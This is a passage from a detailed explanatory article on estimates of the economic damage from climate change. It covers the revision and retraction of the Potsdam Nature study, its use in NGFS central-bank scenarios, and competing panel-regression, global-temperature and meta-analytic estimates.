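The researchers posted a revised analysis on the day the first critique appeared. They corrected the Uzbek data, added controls to limit the influence of anomalies and widened the margins of error to allow for correlation between regions. The table compares the two versions, using figures from PIK's *Nature study on economic damages from climate change revised* (2025) and The Times of Central Asia.

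| | Original | Revision |
|---|---|---|
| Average income loss by mid-century | 19% | 17% |
| Range | 11–29% | 6–31% |
| Yearly cost, in 2005 international dollars | $38 trillion | $32 trillion |
| Cost compared with that of limiting warming to 2°C | 6 times | 5 times |
| Probability that losses differ between emission scenarios by 2050 | 99% | 90% |

The 17% is the population-weighted average of all regions' percentage losses, not a share of world GDP. A 20% loss therefore counts as much per person in a poor region as in a rich one. The revised losses are concentrated even more in poor regions, so the dollar cost fell by more than the percentage did.

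Bearpark and colleagues got a mid-century loss of 6% by dropping Uzbekistan, while Kotz and colleagues got 17% by correcting its data and changing their model. According to The Times of Central Asia, the changes dealt with breaks between data sources and with long-term economic trends. Each change may well be an improvement. But the estimate nearly triples depending on which corrections a researcher makes, and Kotz and colleagues chose theirs after the critique, so it's hard to say that 17% is more reliable than 6%.

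Schötz was not satisfied with the revision either. Its main analysis ignored correlation between regions more than 500 km apart, on the assumption that correlation fades with distance. He told Retraction Watch (2025) that the regions missed this way are linked because they belong to the same economic zone, however far apart they are. His own figures support this. Within a country, regions more than 1,000 km apart have a correlation of 0.66, practically the same as the 0.65 for closer ones. Across borders, the correlation is 0.17 for regions within 1,000 km of each other and about zero beyond that. Correlation therefore falls with distance overall, but largely because distant regions are usually in different countries. PIK (2025) replied in a statement to Retraction Watch that the revision also reports the uncertainty with a 1,000 km limit and with the country grouping that Schötz prefers.

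Nature decided that the changes were too extensive for a correction, and the authors retracted the paper on 3 December 2025. They "broadly agree" with the critiques but defend three conclusions as consistent with the wider literature: climate change does substantial economic harm, the harm exceeds the cost of ambitious emission cuts, and the countries hit hardest are poor and have emitted least.

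The second of these conclusions is the most open to doubt. If the dollar loss shrank in proportion to the 6% estimate, it would still be about twice the cost of limiting warming to 2°C. But the comparison is less useful than it sounds because, according to the study, past emissions and slow-moving economies have already made most of the mid-century loss unavoidable. Cutting emissions would mostly prevent losses in later decades, for which the two critiques found the projections least reliable.

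PIK's *Authors retract Nature study on economic damages from climate change* (2025) announced that the authors would submit a new version for peer review but gave no date. The authors have posted at least one more version since *Author correction of "The economic commitment of climate change"* (2025), which set out the August changes.

### What the central banks did

By then the result had entered financial regulation. The Network for Greening the Financial System (NGFS), a group of 147 central banks and supervisors, publishes climate scenarios that banks and regulators use to test how lenders would cope with climate losses. In November 2024 it built the Potsdam damage function into the fifth edition of its long-term scenarios, describing the function as the latest scientific evidence (NGFS, 2024). Projected losses from physical damage became two to four times as large as in the previous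 edition, depending on the scenario, according to *New NGFS scenarios*, an analysis by the bank ABN AMRO.

After the critiques appeared, the network posted a notice that the revision of the paper had a limited effect on the results. On the day of the retraction, NGFS (2025) told users to bear it in mind when applying the scenarios. The warning covers every output that includes the Potsdam losses, such as GDP projections that combine physical damage with the cost of climate policy. The function isn't used in projections of policy costs alone, in the network's short-term scenarios, or in its estimates of losses from storms and other sudden events, which it carried over from the previous edition. The network promised a new method for its next long-term scenarios, due at the end of 2026, and set up an independent scientific committee to advise on them.

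When the NGFS adopted the function, it published a list of the function's limitations, including missing harms such as sea-level rise. The list could not have included a fault in the underlying data, which peer reviewers had also missed.

### Eight hundred versions of one regression

The Potsdam study contained a correctable error. A more difficult problem is that, even when the data are correct, many different regressions fit them about equally well.

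Newell, Prest and Sexton (2021), in *The GDP-Temperature relationship*, estimated 800 plausible versions of the equation linking a country's temperature to its GDP. They varied the shape of the temperature curve, the controls and trends, and whether temperature affects the level of GDP or its growth. They scored each version by cross-validation, which means estimating the equation on part of the data and measuring its error in predicting the rest. This penalizes equations that fit past data only because they are flexible.

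Many different equations predicted equally well, including some with no temperature effect, but they gave very different losses for 2100. Among the best-performing versions with growth effects, the 95% range ran from an 84% loss of GDP to a 359% gain. Versions with level effects clustered around losses of 1–3%, close to those in the older integrated assessment models.

Newell and colleagues found statistically significant harm to GDP in poor countries and to farming, but none for rich countries or for GDP growth. Pielke goes too far in describing their paper as finding no statistically significant effect of temperature on GDP in any of the 800 versions of the model.

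Equal cross-validation scores with and without temperature are weak evidence that temperature doesn't matter, because growth depends on so much else. Emmerling, Waidelich and colleagues (2026) re-estimated the Burke regression on International Monetary Fund (IMF) data in *When Forecasts Meet Reality*. Temperature and rainfall explained 0.3% of the variation in growth left after the fixed effects and trends. An equation that captures this effect perfectly has a typical error only about 0.15% smaller than one that leaves out the weather. If the typical error is five percentage points of growth, the improvement is less than a hundredth of a point. Cross-validation can hardly detect so small an improvement, although the same effect compounded over 90 years is enough to remove a fifth of world income.

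Newell and colleagues showed that predictive accuracy can't settle the argument over growth effects. Anyone who prefers one version of the equation needs another reason, such as the evidence on technology that Nath and colleagues use.

### Six observations out of six thousand

In *The empirically inscrutable climate-economy relationship*, a preprint released in April 2026, Finbar Curtin and Matt Burgess of the University of Wyoming argue that historical data can't give a reliable estimate of the economic damage from climate change. They support this by replicating three prominent studies: one by Burke and colleagues, one by Kahn and colleagues, and one by Bilal and Känzig, which uses global instead of local temperature.

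One argument against these estimates is that the effect of temperature differs both between countries and over time. El Salvador and Iraq have the same average temperature, but GDP responds differently to heat in a tropical service economy than in a desert oil state. A country's response also changes as it gets richer and adapts. Each country has only one history, so no regression can estimate a separate response for every place and period. Researchers instead pool the countries and assume that a single curve fits all of them from 1960 to the present.

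Pooling data from many countries lets events in one country affect the projections for all the others. Rwanda's genocide happened in a hot year and Armenia's economy collapsed with the Soviet Union in a cold one, though neither event had much to do with the weather. When Curtin and Burgess removed six such observations from the more than 6,000 in the Burke regression, the estimated effect shrank by about a quarter. Removing nine from the Kahn regression weakened that result as well.

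The outlier test weakens the estimates less than it appears to. Any estimate shrinks when a researcher removes the observations that support it most, and Pielke acknowledges in his notes on the paper that neither effect disappears. Losing a quarter of the effect would leave the Burke projection well above the DICE estimate. Still, that is a lot of influence for 0.1% of the data, and a careful reader would not want the events concerned to carry any weight.

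The instability over time is harder to dismiss. The Burke effect disappears in data from after 2000, and the Kahn estimates also change with the period. Countries may have adapted, but that would contradict Burke and colleagues' finding that the curve was the same before and after 1990. The original effect may also have been partly a coincidence. A shorter period also has fewer observations, so some loss of statistical significance is likely even if the underlying relationship has not changed.

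The results that Bilal and Känzig use to set the size of their damage function change when Curtin and Burgess account for El Niño, the natural warming of the Pacific that recurs every few years. A second data set gives more stable results but leaves out many of the countries most sensitive to climate.

Curtin and Burgess sent the paper to all three teams before releasing it, and several of the researchers commented on drafts. They conclude that the cost of climate change is so uncertain that governments should stop choosing policies as if one figure were correct, and should look for policies that would work under many different estimates. They don't claim that climate change is harmless. The uncertainty may be easier to reduce than they say, because their replications cover three studies that rely on national output, and evidence on crops, deaths or working hours doesn't all share the same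 weaknesses.

Pielke reads the preprint as evidence against the whole literature, and asks what should happen to hundreds of other papers if the Potsdam study deserved retraction. In his notes, he concedes that a data error is a different kind of problem from sensitivity to modeling choices. The retraction followed from the Uzbek data and the missing correlations, not from the mix-up between decimals and percentage points that Pielke blames. Nature had corrected that misprint in July 2024, more than a year before the retraction.

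### Checking damage functions against growth forecasts

Emmerling and colleagues tested the estimates on past events, using IMF forecasts as a stand-in for the no-warming baseline. Twice a year, the IMF forecasts growth in more than 180 countries for the current year and the next five. Its economists know a lot about each country's finances, industries and government, but they don't predict its weather. In principle, the effects of unusual weather should therefore appear only in the forecast errors.

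The first test was a placebo test, in which Emmerling and colleagues ran the Burke regression on actual growth and then on the growth that the IMF had forecast a year or more ahead. Actual growth produced nearly the original curve, but forecast growth did not produce the curve. If slow trends in hot countries, such as weakening institutions, had caused the Burke result, forecasters would have known about those trends and their forecasts would have produced the curve too. The test is good evidence against this explanation, which is one of the oldest objections to panel regressions.

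Comparing actual growth with IMF forecasts does not help with the outliers, however. IMF economists foresaw neither the Rwandan genocide nor that year's temperature, so a coincidence between the two would appear in actual growth but not in the forecasts, just as a real effect of temperature would.

In the second test, Emmerling and colleagues took the forecasts made each fall from 2010 to 2014, which covered the years 2011–2019. They adjusted each forecast by the loss or gain that a damage function attributes to the weather that followed, and checked whether this brought the forecast closer to what happened. They repeated this for nine damage functions. Without adjustment, the average error was 6.25% of a country's starting income per person. The table gives the improvement for six of the nine functions. COACCH is a European model built up from damages in individual sectors.

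| Adjustment to the forecast | Reduction in the average error, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Howard and Sterner's pooled function | 0.36 |
| COACCH | 0.16 |
| DICE-2023 | 0.06 |
| Burke and colleagues | 0.04 |
| Kahn and colleagues | 0.04 |
| Bilal and Känzig | −0.25 (error grew) |
| No climate effect, but average optimism removed | 0.56 |

A damage function can improve IMF forecasts even if the losses it predicts aren't real. The forecasts have usually been too optimistic since the 1970s, before the world had warmed much, so any function that predicts losses everywhere will improve them. Subtracting the average optimism works better than any damage function. Emmerling and colleagues found that nearly all of the improvement from damage functions came from lowering the world average. Several functions made predictions of the differences between countries worse, and those differences are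 the better test because general optimism can't produce them.

The test is more informative about very large short-run damage. Between 2014 and 2019, the Bilal and Känzig function predicts heavy losses in Canada, Japan, Egypt, Eritrea and Madagascar, where income per person in fact grew, sometimes faster than forecast. Both can be true only if these economies would otherwise have grown far faster than optimistic forecasters expected. However, the function did improve the forecasts when Emmerling and colleagues scored only the total error after five years. They conclude that it may overstate near-term damage, but that this doesn't refute its long-term projections.

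They also combined five of the nine functions, leaving out those that made the forecasts worse overall or clearly worsened the predicted differences between countries. They weighted the five by how much each improved the forecasts, and estimated that warming since 2010 had lowered Europe's GDP in 2023 by about 1.0%. More than half of the weight goes to the Howard and Sterner function. It does best largely because it lowers every forecast, so the forecasts' optimism also affects the 1.0% estimate.

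The world warmed by only about 0.2°C during the test years. DICE puts the loss from that much warming at roughly 0.14% of output, far smaller than the average forecast error of 6.25%. DICE and the Burke curve therefore score almost the same, even though their losses for nearly 5°C of warming in 2100 are 8–9% and 23% respectively.

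## Estimates based on global temperature

Bilal and Känzig's damage function, which performed worst against the IMF forecasts, also projects by far the largest losses for about 3°C of warming, at more than half of world income per person by 2100. It is estimated from changes in global temperature over time, which most panel regressions deliberately remove.

### What year fixed effects remove

Year fixed effects keep a world recession in a hot year from looking like heat damage, but they also absorb any real harm that a hot year does to every country at once.

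The economist Eben Lazarus, who discussed the first draft of the study at a conference in June 2024, summed up the problem in one equation:

Growth in a country = α + β × (its own temperature) + θ × (world temperature) + everything else

β is the effect of a country's own heat, and θ is the extra effect of a hot world. Climate change raises both temperatures, so its full effect is β + θ, but comparing countries within a year can only reveal β.

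Suppose each degree of local warming reduces a country's output by 1%, and each degree of global warming reduces every country's output by another 10%. In a year when the world is 0.2°C hotter than usual, country A is 0.3°C hotter and loses 2.3%, while country B is 0.1°C hotter and loses 2.1%. The losses differ by 0.2 points and the temperatures by 0.2°C, so a regression comparing the two countries gives a loss of 1% per degree. But if the whole world warmed by one degree, each country would lose 11%.

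θ could also be positive. Lazarus mentions the case where a hot world prompts investments in adaptation that benefit other countries too. Panel regressions would then overstate the damage.

### From temperature surprises to a loss per degree

To estimate β + θ together, a researcher has to give up year fixed effects and compare the world with itself over time. In the version published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2026, Bilal and Känzig do this with two data sets, one covering 173 countries from 1960 to 2019 and the other 43 countries from 1860 to 2019. They can't simply compare income with temperature, because both have risen for a century and a regression would find a meaningless link between them. They use temperature surprises instead, in four steps:

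1. Predict each year's global temperature from the temperatures of two or more years earlier. The part the prediction misses is the surprise. Most surprises come from natural events such as El Niño and volcanic eruptions, and they typically last about two years.
2. Use local projections to trace GDP per person over the ten years after a surprise, controlling for recessions, commodity prices and American interest rates.
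3. Trace global temperature over the same years.
4. Divide the cumulative fall in GDP by the cumulative rise in temperature.

When scaled up to 1°C, an unexpected rise in global temperature lowers GDP per person by 2–3% in the same year and by 14% after six years (95% interval 6–22%). In the longer data set, the loss peaks at 18% after five years. The temperature stays about half a degree higher for a decade, so these figures include damage from the later heat. If the extra heat lasted only one year, the loss would peak at just over 5%.

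The division in the last step, which Nath and colleagues also use, gives the effect of a permanent one-degree rise in temperature, a loss of 22% in the shorter data set and 34% in the longer one. The first draft's figure of 12% per degree, which still circulates, is the peak loss after a temporary, unexpected rise, before this division.

When Bilal and Känzig apply the same method to each country's own temperature, they estimate a loss of 3% per degree of permanent warming, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero and almost the same as Nath and colleagues' result. Their large estimate therefore comes from using global temperature, not from their other choices of method.

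### A 53% loss in 2100

Bilal and Känzig then put their estimate into a growth model much like the economic half of DICE. Warming lowers productivity, and people respond by changing how much they save and invest. A single year that is 1°C hotter lowers productivity by as much as 4% two years later, and the effect fades over about a decade. Because they require the effect to fade, permanent warming lowers the level of productivity over several years but not its long-run growth rate. Their projected losses are large, but unlike those in the Burke projection, they do not compound indefinitely.

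They apply this to a world that warms by another 2°C between 2024 and 2100. The table compares the results with those of the same model fitted to local temperature.

| | Fitted to global temperature | Fitted to local temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of GDP per person | 53% in 2100 (95% interval 29–77%) | 9% in the long run |
| Loss of welfare, as a permanent cut in consumption from 2024 | 35% | 5% |
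| Social cost of carbon, per ton | $1,207 ($399–$2,015) | $149 |

None of the local results is statistically significant. With underlying growth of 2% a year, average income in 2100 would still be 2.1 times its 2024 level after a 53% loss. The figures cover only GDP and consumption. Bilal, Känzig and Lisiecki have since studied deaths in *Global Temperature and Global Mortality* (2026).

Bilal and Känzig describe their scenario of 2°C of further warming as 3°C above pre-industrial levels, counting the warming so far as about 1°C. Warming so far is closer to 1.4°C, so another 2°C would bring the total to about 3.4°C. Current policies point to about 1.4°C of further warming by 2100, for which their damage function implies a loss of roughly 41% (1 − 0.47^0.7).

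The social cost of carbon can be calculated almost directly from the loss per degree. They assume that emitting a billion tons of carbon, or 3.67 billion tons of carbon dioxide, eventually warms the Earth by 0.002°C. A billion tons of carbon dioxide therefore adds about 0.00055°C. At a loss of 26% per degree and a world output of roughly $190 trillion, that costs $27 billion a year, or $27 a year for each ton of carbon dioxide. Continued forever and discounted at 2%, that loss is worth about $1,350 today. Their figure is a little lower, partly because the warming and the damage take years to build up.

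The social cost of carbon affects whether a country benefits from cutting emissions alone. Bilal and Känzig put the average cost of cutting a ton at $80. If the social cost is $149 a ton, a country would need to bear 54% of the world's damage for the cut to pay off for it. If the social cost is $1,207, that share falls below 7%, which makes unilateral cuts worthwhile for an economy as large as the United States.

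### Extreme weather

Bilal and Känzig argue that global temperature does more harm than a country's own temperature because it predicts extreme weather, which local average temperature barely does. Storms and heavy rain depend on ocean warmth and moisture in the air, regardless of the temperature in the country they hit. For each country and year, Bilal and Känzig counted the days with unusual heat, drought, rain or wind relative to 1950–1980. They then estimated how an unexpected change in global temperature affects the number of such days, and how those days affect GDP.

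| Kind of day | Change in frequency after a 1°C global surprise | Largest resulting fall in GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme heat | About five times as frequent | 2% |
| Drought | +15% | 1.5% |
| Extreme rain | Over +50% | 0.5% |
| Extreme wind | Nearly +40% | 0.4% |

These four factors and local temperature together account for slightly more than half of the total damage over the decade. Ocean temperature also predicts the fall in GDP better than land temperature does, as expected if the oceans drive the damaging weather, although Bilal and Känzig call that comparison noisy.

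This makes a loss well above 3% per degree more believable. The other half of the effect still has no identified cause. It could come from harms that the four measures miss, such as floods lasting weeks, or the headline estimate could be too high.

Losses are also spread more evenly across regions than in the Burke projection. They peak at close to 20% in Southeast Asia and sub-Saharan Africa, and at about 10% in Europe and North America. The regional figures are imprecise. Owen and Schneider, in *The Global Versus Local Identification of Macroeconomic Damages*, consider the global signal informative but object that a single link between temperature and GDP obscures which regions are exposed and how warming harms them.

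### Adding world weather to older models

A second team reached large losses by a simpler route. Neal, Newell and Pitman (2025), in *Reconsidering the macroeconomic damage of severe warming*, took three existing panel models and added the world's average temperature and rainfall to each. In the case of the Burke regression, this means adding one term:

Growth = country constant + β₁T + β₂T² + θ × (world temperature) + country trends

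T is the country's own temperature, and rainfall enters in the same way. The regressions leave out year fixed effects, which would absorb the global temperature term completely. The table gives the median loss of world GDP in 2100 under very high emissions (SSP5-8.5), relative to a low-emissions scenario.

| Model | Country's own weather only | With world weather added |
|---|---|---|
| Burke and colleagues | 28% | 86% |
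| Kotz and colleagues (the Potsdam model) | 11% | 40% |
| Kahn and colleagues | 4% | 19% |

The losses are largest in the Burke model, where a hotter world permanently lowers growth, and smallest in the Kahn model, where people adapt to each new climate. The gains in cold countries disappear once world weather is included. The Burke model projects that Greenland would be 139% richer in 2100 without world weather, but that even the least affected country would lose 43% with it. The fault in the Potsdam data doesn't affect the middle row, because Neal and colleagues applied the method to national GDP figures from the World Bank.

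When the study fitted the damage function in DICE-2023 to these losses, the optimal policy limited warming to about 1.7°C instead of 2.7°C. This may exaggerate the change, because the study measured warming from a low-emission future that is already nearly 2°C warmer than 1765, the baseline in DICE. If the study used the fitted curve without adjusting for this difference, the loss in DICE at 3°C above 1765 would be one that the study projects only at nearly 5°C.

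Neal and colleagues also point out that their projections extrapolate far beyond their data. World temperature in their sample has a standard deviation of 0.43°C, and the projected average for 2100 under SSP5-8.5 is 14 standard deviations above the sample mean. Extrapolation is a smaller problem for local temperature than for global temperature, because some countries are already as hot as others will become, while no country has ever experienced a hotter world.

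### Sixty years of one planet

Bilal and Känzig's study covers 173 countries, but they all share the same global temperature in any year. The shorter data set therefore has only 60 yearly observations of global temperature, and perhaps 30 separate episodes, since temperature surprises last about two years. The study's margins of error allow for this, which is one reason the interval around the 14% estimate is as wide as 6–22%.

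The temperature surprises are also small. A typical one of 0.1°C would lower world income by 1.4% six years later, which is well within ordinary business-cycle variation. A few recessions that happened to follow warm years could therefore produce much of the result. When Lazarus left out a few years at a time, he found two influential episodes, a cold surprise before the boom of the late 1960s and a warm one before the recession of the early 1980s. The usual explanation for that recession is oil prices and high interest rates. Using only data after 1980 roughly halved the effect estimated from world totals but did not shrink the effect estimated from country data. Controlling for recessions that follow warm years would not solve the problem, because they could be part of the damage.

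Bilal and Känzig replied with many checks. Dropping any single year changes their estimates little, and the estimates are similar for 1960–2007, 1980–2019 and, in the longer data set, 1860–1928. They concede that the results for short periods are stable only with controls for recessions, oil prices and interest rates. This is a reason to be more cautious about the results of Neal and colleagues, whose equations don't include such controls.

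The most persuasive check restores year fixed effects. Bilal and Känzig could include them by measuring temperature over areas larger than a country but smaller than the world, so that temperature shocks differ between places in the same year. They report broadly comparable results, which a worldwide recession could not produce by itself.

Output can also affect temperature. An economic boom puts more sulfur dioxide into the air, which reflects sunlight and cools the Earth, so cool years could coincide with high output even if heat did no harm. Adjusting for sulfur, carbon dioxide and methane made almost no difference to the estimates. Yearly swings in carbon dioxide emissions change the temperature by 0.005°C at most, while natural swings are about 0.1°C.

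The Breakthrough Institute's *When Activist Research Contradicts the Consensus*, a 2024 critique of the first draft, objected that the result depended on a single method of extracting temperature surprises. The published article reports similar results with three other methods, including simple year-to-year changes.

Lazarus concluded that the headline figures weren't certain, but that the study had led him to expect larger damage than he had before. This seems about right, because the checks make coincidence unlikely but can't distinguish a loss of 22% per degree from one of 10%.

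### From a two-year surprise to permanent warming

Applying the estimated effects of temperature surprises to climate change requires two further assumptions, which Bilal and Känzig state. The first is that harm is proportional to warming, so that 2°C does 20 times as much harm as 0.1°C. They found no sign of a different pattern in the recorded surprises, but all of those were small. The second is that people respond to warming they expect to last as they do to an unexpected warm spell. The growth model partly addresses this because its households foresee the warming and adjust their saving, but it leaves out new crops, sea walls and migration. Such adaptation would make the real loss smaller than the estimate, while tipping points would make it larger.

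Warm spells caused by El Niño may also differ in kind from climate change. El Niño brings drought to some parts of the tropics and floods to others, and these changes in rainfall may do as much harm as the warming. Curtin objects that the method assumes 0.1°C of warming from El Niño has the same effect as 0.1°C of climate change. His replication with Burgess found that the results for 1960–2019 were sensitive to El Niño and changed when they added long-run controls. Bilal and Känzig report that controlling for an El Niño index, or for volcanic eruptions, leaves their estimates nearly unchanged. The two teams disagree about the same data, so the answer evidently depends on how researchers remove the effect of El Niño.

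### The income the world should already have lost

If a degree of warming lowers income by more than 20%, the warming since 1960 should already have caused large losses. Bilal and Känzig accept this, and calculate that world GDP per person would be about 25% higher today if the world had not warmed between 1960 and 2019. They also calculate that past warming alone will leave GDP per person 32% below its potential by 2040. In DICE, the loss from all warming since 1765 is about 0.7%.

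They argue that nobody noticed the loss because the warming came in small steps. If income would be 25% higher without the warming, the loss is 20% (1 − 1/1.25). Spread over 59 years, that lowers growth by about 0.4 percentage points a year, which is hard to see when growth varies by several points between good and bad years.

This explains why no single year stands out, but it is less convincing over decades. In their calculation, the drag on growth increases over time until it takes away as much as a third of the average growth rate. If average growth is about 2% a year and has been roughly steady, growth without warming must have risen from 2% to about 2.7%, and warming must have canceled almost exactly that increase. That could have happened, since China and India grew very fast in those decades. But it requires a coincidence, and we can't test it by comparing countries, because the supposed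 loss affects all of them. I find this the strongest reason to think the true figure is below 20% per degree.

### Spillovers between countries

In a panel regression, each country serves as a comparison for the others. That works only if the weather in one country does not affect the others. A drought in Brazil raises the price of soybeans, which helps farmers in Iowa and hurts pig farmers in China, so neither the United States nor China is an unaffected comparison.

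*Quantifying climate damages when regions trade* (Astier, Barrows and colleagues, 2026) shows that the data cannot identify every effect of one country's weather on another's output. If weather in any country can affect output in every country, 173 countries have 173 × 173, or almost 30,000, separate effects, while sixty years of data give about 10,000 observations. No regression can estimate more effects than it has observations, so every method has to rule out most of the effects by assumption.

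Astier and colleagues show that, under the common assumptions, a panel regression with year fixed effects can at best estimate how much more one country loses than another. That may be enough to decide which countries need the most aid. It can't estimate how much either country loses, because the year fixed effects remove any loss shared by both. In their simulations, such regressions usually understated the damage. Bilal and Känzig's method includes the shared loss but also picks up unrelated shocks to the world economy, and its estimates were too high or too low, depending on the size of those shocks.

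Astier and colleagues use trade theory to supply the missing information. In a standard trade model, a shock in one country reaches the others only through prices, wages and the movement of workers between industries, effects that economists can calculate from trade data. For each industry, they then estimate the two remaining unknowns, which are how much climate changes its productivity and how strongly its trade responds to costs. They find that the warming between 1991 and 2019 lowered countries' gross output by 4.7% on average, and by up to 28% in the worst-hit countries. They estimate that each further degree of global warming lowers the world's gross output by 4.6%, compared with 1–3% in most panel studies and about 20% in Bilal and Känzig.

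The method did much better than the others in the simulations, but it had an advantage because the simulated economies follow the same trade theory that it assumes. It also counts only spillovers through trade, and it would miss damage from ocean-driven storms unless the local climate data reflect them. Gross output differs from GDP because it includes the goods that firms sell to one another.

Trade therefore seems to explain only a small part of the gap between local and global estimates. Bilal and Känzig reached the same conclusion with data on trade between pairs of countries. Current policies imply 1.4°C of further warming by 2100, which would reduce output by about 2% in DICE, about 6% in Astier and colleagues' estimate and about 41% in Bilal and Känzig's.

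## Pooled estimates and the overall range

The estimates differ widely, so people who need one number can pick a study, as the central banks did, or combine the studies, usually through meta-analysis. Medical researchers use this method to pool trials of the same treatment.

In the simplest form of pooling, the researcher plots every published estimate, with warming along the bottom and the loss up the side, and finds the curve that comes closest to the points. Suppose three studies put the loss at 1% for 2.5°C, 3% for 3°C and 9% for 3°C. The best-fitting quadratic curve gives a loss of 5.1% at 3°C. If the researcher rejects the 9% study, the curve gives 2.5%. If the 3% figure appears in three papers by the same author and the researcher counts all three, the curve gives 4.2%. The result depends mostly on decisions the researcher makes before fitting the curve.

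Pooled estimates of climate damage differ by a factor of six or more. In 2017, Nordhaus and Moffat found a loss of about 2% at 3°C of warming, while Peter Howard and Thomas Sterner found 7–8%, or 9–10% with catastrophic damage. According to *Between Two Worlds* (2022), Nordhaus used both damage functions in his Nobel paper to show how uncertain damages were. Barrage and Nordhaus later pooled newer studies for DICE-2023 and got 1.62%, before their additions for tipping points and missing harms. *Methodology Matters* (2025), Howard and Sterner's update, gives a best estimate of 7.1–12.6%.

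The equations in *A meta-analysis of the total economic impact of climate change* (Tol, 2024) imply an average loss of 1.9% at 3°C of warming, though the paper does not state a loss at that temperature. Tol fits several curves to the same data points and averages them, giving more weight to those that fit better. Seven of the eight curves in his table give losses between 1.5% and 2.4% at 3°C. The eighth, an exponential curve, gives 0.1% and has almost no weight. The printed weights add up to 107%, so the 1.9% average uses weights rescaled to 100%.

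### Which studies count

Tol uses 69 estimates from 39 studies. Howard and Sterner's update uses 105 estimates from 38 studies, up from 26 estimates from 20 studies in 2017. Howard and Sterner include regressions on yearly weather, most of which Tol leaves out of his main curve.

Tol justifies this decision by arguing that people respond differently to a hot year than to a hot century, and that a permanent growth effect contradicts the standard theory of economic growth. He compares the groups of studies at 4.3°C of warming in 2100. Regressions that tie growth to the level of temperature, as Burke and colleagues do, together imply a loss of 36% of output, while those that tie growth to the change in temperature imply 1.6%. His pooled curve, which counts only market losses, gives 1.8%. Including the first group with the others therefore makes the average loss much larger.

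Tol also disputes individual entries in the 2017 list. One is a loss of 11.5% at 3°C attributed to a 1995 paper by Meyer and Cooper, which he says doesn't contain that number. Howard and Sterner had recalculated it because the paper valued damage in poor countries at rich-country prices. The recalculation is defensible, but it makes the figure partly theirs. A stronger objection is that six of the papers, according to Tol, contain no new estimate of total damage. About 140 similar papers existed by 2017, and he sees no reason to include only those six. For the update, Howard and Sterner (2026) say they wrote down their selection rules in advance, added a quality test, and had two people enter the data separately.

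Tol's list also has some odd entries, including his own 2002 study, in which 1°C of warming makes the world 2.3% better off, and a 2015 study in which 4.6°C makes it 5.1% better off. It includes nine versions of the Newell regression, two of which show gains at 4.3°C. He gives each study a total weight of one, so the nine versions together count no more than any other study. He concludes that researchers agree the loss or gain is at most 10% of income, though his list also contains an expert survey with losses of 16% at 5°C and 25% at 7°C.

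### Repeats and weights

Nordhaus and a few others produced many of the early estimates and often updated or reused them. Five of the 13 studies in Nordhaus's 2013 regression were his own. Counting each update as new evidence gives the most prolific authors the most weight and makes the pooled estimate look more certain than it is.

In 2017, Howard and Sterner deleted repeated estimates, which cut their list from 43 to 26 and raised its average loss from 6.3% to 9.5%. Nordhaus and Moffat kept repeats but gave them less weight. Tol also kept them, then tested their effect by counting each family of related studies once. His central curve hardly moved, but the margin of error grew because he had fewer independent estimates. The effect of repeats therefore depends on the rest of the list, and the economists don't agree on which studies are repeats. Tol objects that Howard and Sterner treated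 his 1995 and 2002 estimates as one study when they had little in common. One was a loss of 1.9% and the other a gain of 2.3%, so deleting either changes the average.

Weights raise the same kind of problem. Nordhaus and Moffat marked down older studies and methods they considered uninformative, which Tol calls arbitrary. Howard and Sterner now weight each estimate by its precision:

Weight = share of the study's vote ÷ (variance of the estimate + variance between studies)

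When the variance between studies is zero, as it is in Howard and Sterner's results, an estimate with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points counts a quarter as much as one with a standard deviation of 5. This is the standard rule in medicine, where every trial reports its margin of error. Many climate studies don't report one, so Howard and Sterner predict it from the studies that do. In their formula, the standard deviation grows with warming, and is another 57 points higher at 3°C if the estimate includes catastrophic damage. Such estimates therefore have very little influence on the curve, and the data provide little evidence of how large the catastrophic part should be.

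*Between Two Worlds* tests how much of the 2017 gap came from these decisions. When it combines the two data sets, keeps Nordhaus's quality weights and controls for method, the estimated loss at 3°C of warming is 7–10% of global income. New weighting rules widen the range to 7–16%. The paper does not resolve the disagreement over weights.

### One equation with switches

The other large difference is what each team does about studies that measure different things. Tol and Nordhaus fit one curve through all the estimates they accept. Howard and Sterner add switches to the equation for the features of each study:

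Loss (%) = 0.622 × T^1.5 + 1.775 × cat × T^1.5 + 1.997 × growth × T

T is warming since pre-industrial times. "Cat" is 1 if a study includes catastrophic damage and 0 otherwise, and "growth" is 1 if it allows warming to affect economic growth. Another variable, left out here, adjusts for studies that compare places at a single date. Howard and Sterner tried many shapes for the curve and kept the one that fit best after a penalty for complexity. An exponent of 1.5 gives a curve between a straight line and the quadratic in DICE.

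At 3°C, T^1.5 is about 5.2, so the formula splits the loss into three parts:

| Part of the loss at 3°C | Size | Coefficient | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary damage | 3.2% | 0.622 | 0.265 |
| Extra if warming affects growth | 6.0% | 1.997 | 1.130 |
| Extra for catastrophic damage | 9.2% | 1.775 | 1.858 |

Only the first part is statistically significant at the 5% level. Its estimate of 3.2% is also fairly close to the other pooled estimates. Tol's curve gives 1.9% and the survey behind DICE-2023 gives 1.62%, both well inside the margin of error of about 0.5% to 5.9%. Most of the difference between the pooled estimates therefore comes from the other two parts. The catastrophic coefficient is smaller than its standard error, so the 38 studies are compatible with a catastrophic part of zero and also with one three times the estimate.

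Including both growth effects and tipping points brings the total to 18.5%. Howard and Sterner weight each by the probability that it belongs in a damage estimate, which lowers the total to 12.6%. The probabilities, 60.2% for growth effects and 62.1% for tipping points, come from a study by Frances Moore and colleagues. Howard and Sterner get their lower figure of 7.1% by replacing the catastrophic part with the much smaller tipping-point estimate that DICE-2023 also uses.

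Weighting by probability is a reasonable way to get one number, but the probabilities don't measure the size of the growth effect. Counting 60% of a six-point effect gives a loss of 3.6 points, an average of two positions that almost nobody on either side of the growth debate would defend. A reader who has already decided between them is better off using 0 or 6.

The Potsdam study was one of the 38. When Howard and Sterner replaced it with the corrected version by Bearpark and colleagues, the growth coefficient fell by almost half, from 1.997 to 1.045, and was no longer statistically significant at the 10% level. The loss at 3°C with growth effects but no catastrophe falls from 9.2% to 6.3%. Putting the new coefficient into their weighted formulas lowers the 12.6% to about 11% and the 7.1% to between 5% and 6%. Howard and Al McGartland write in The Regulatory Review's *Economists Still Agree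 on Climate Change* that the loss is still 7% without the retracted paper, but they may have dropped the paper without adding its corrected version. The central estimate doesn't depend on the Potsdam study, although much of the evidence for a growth effect did.

### Disagreement between methods

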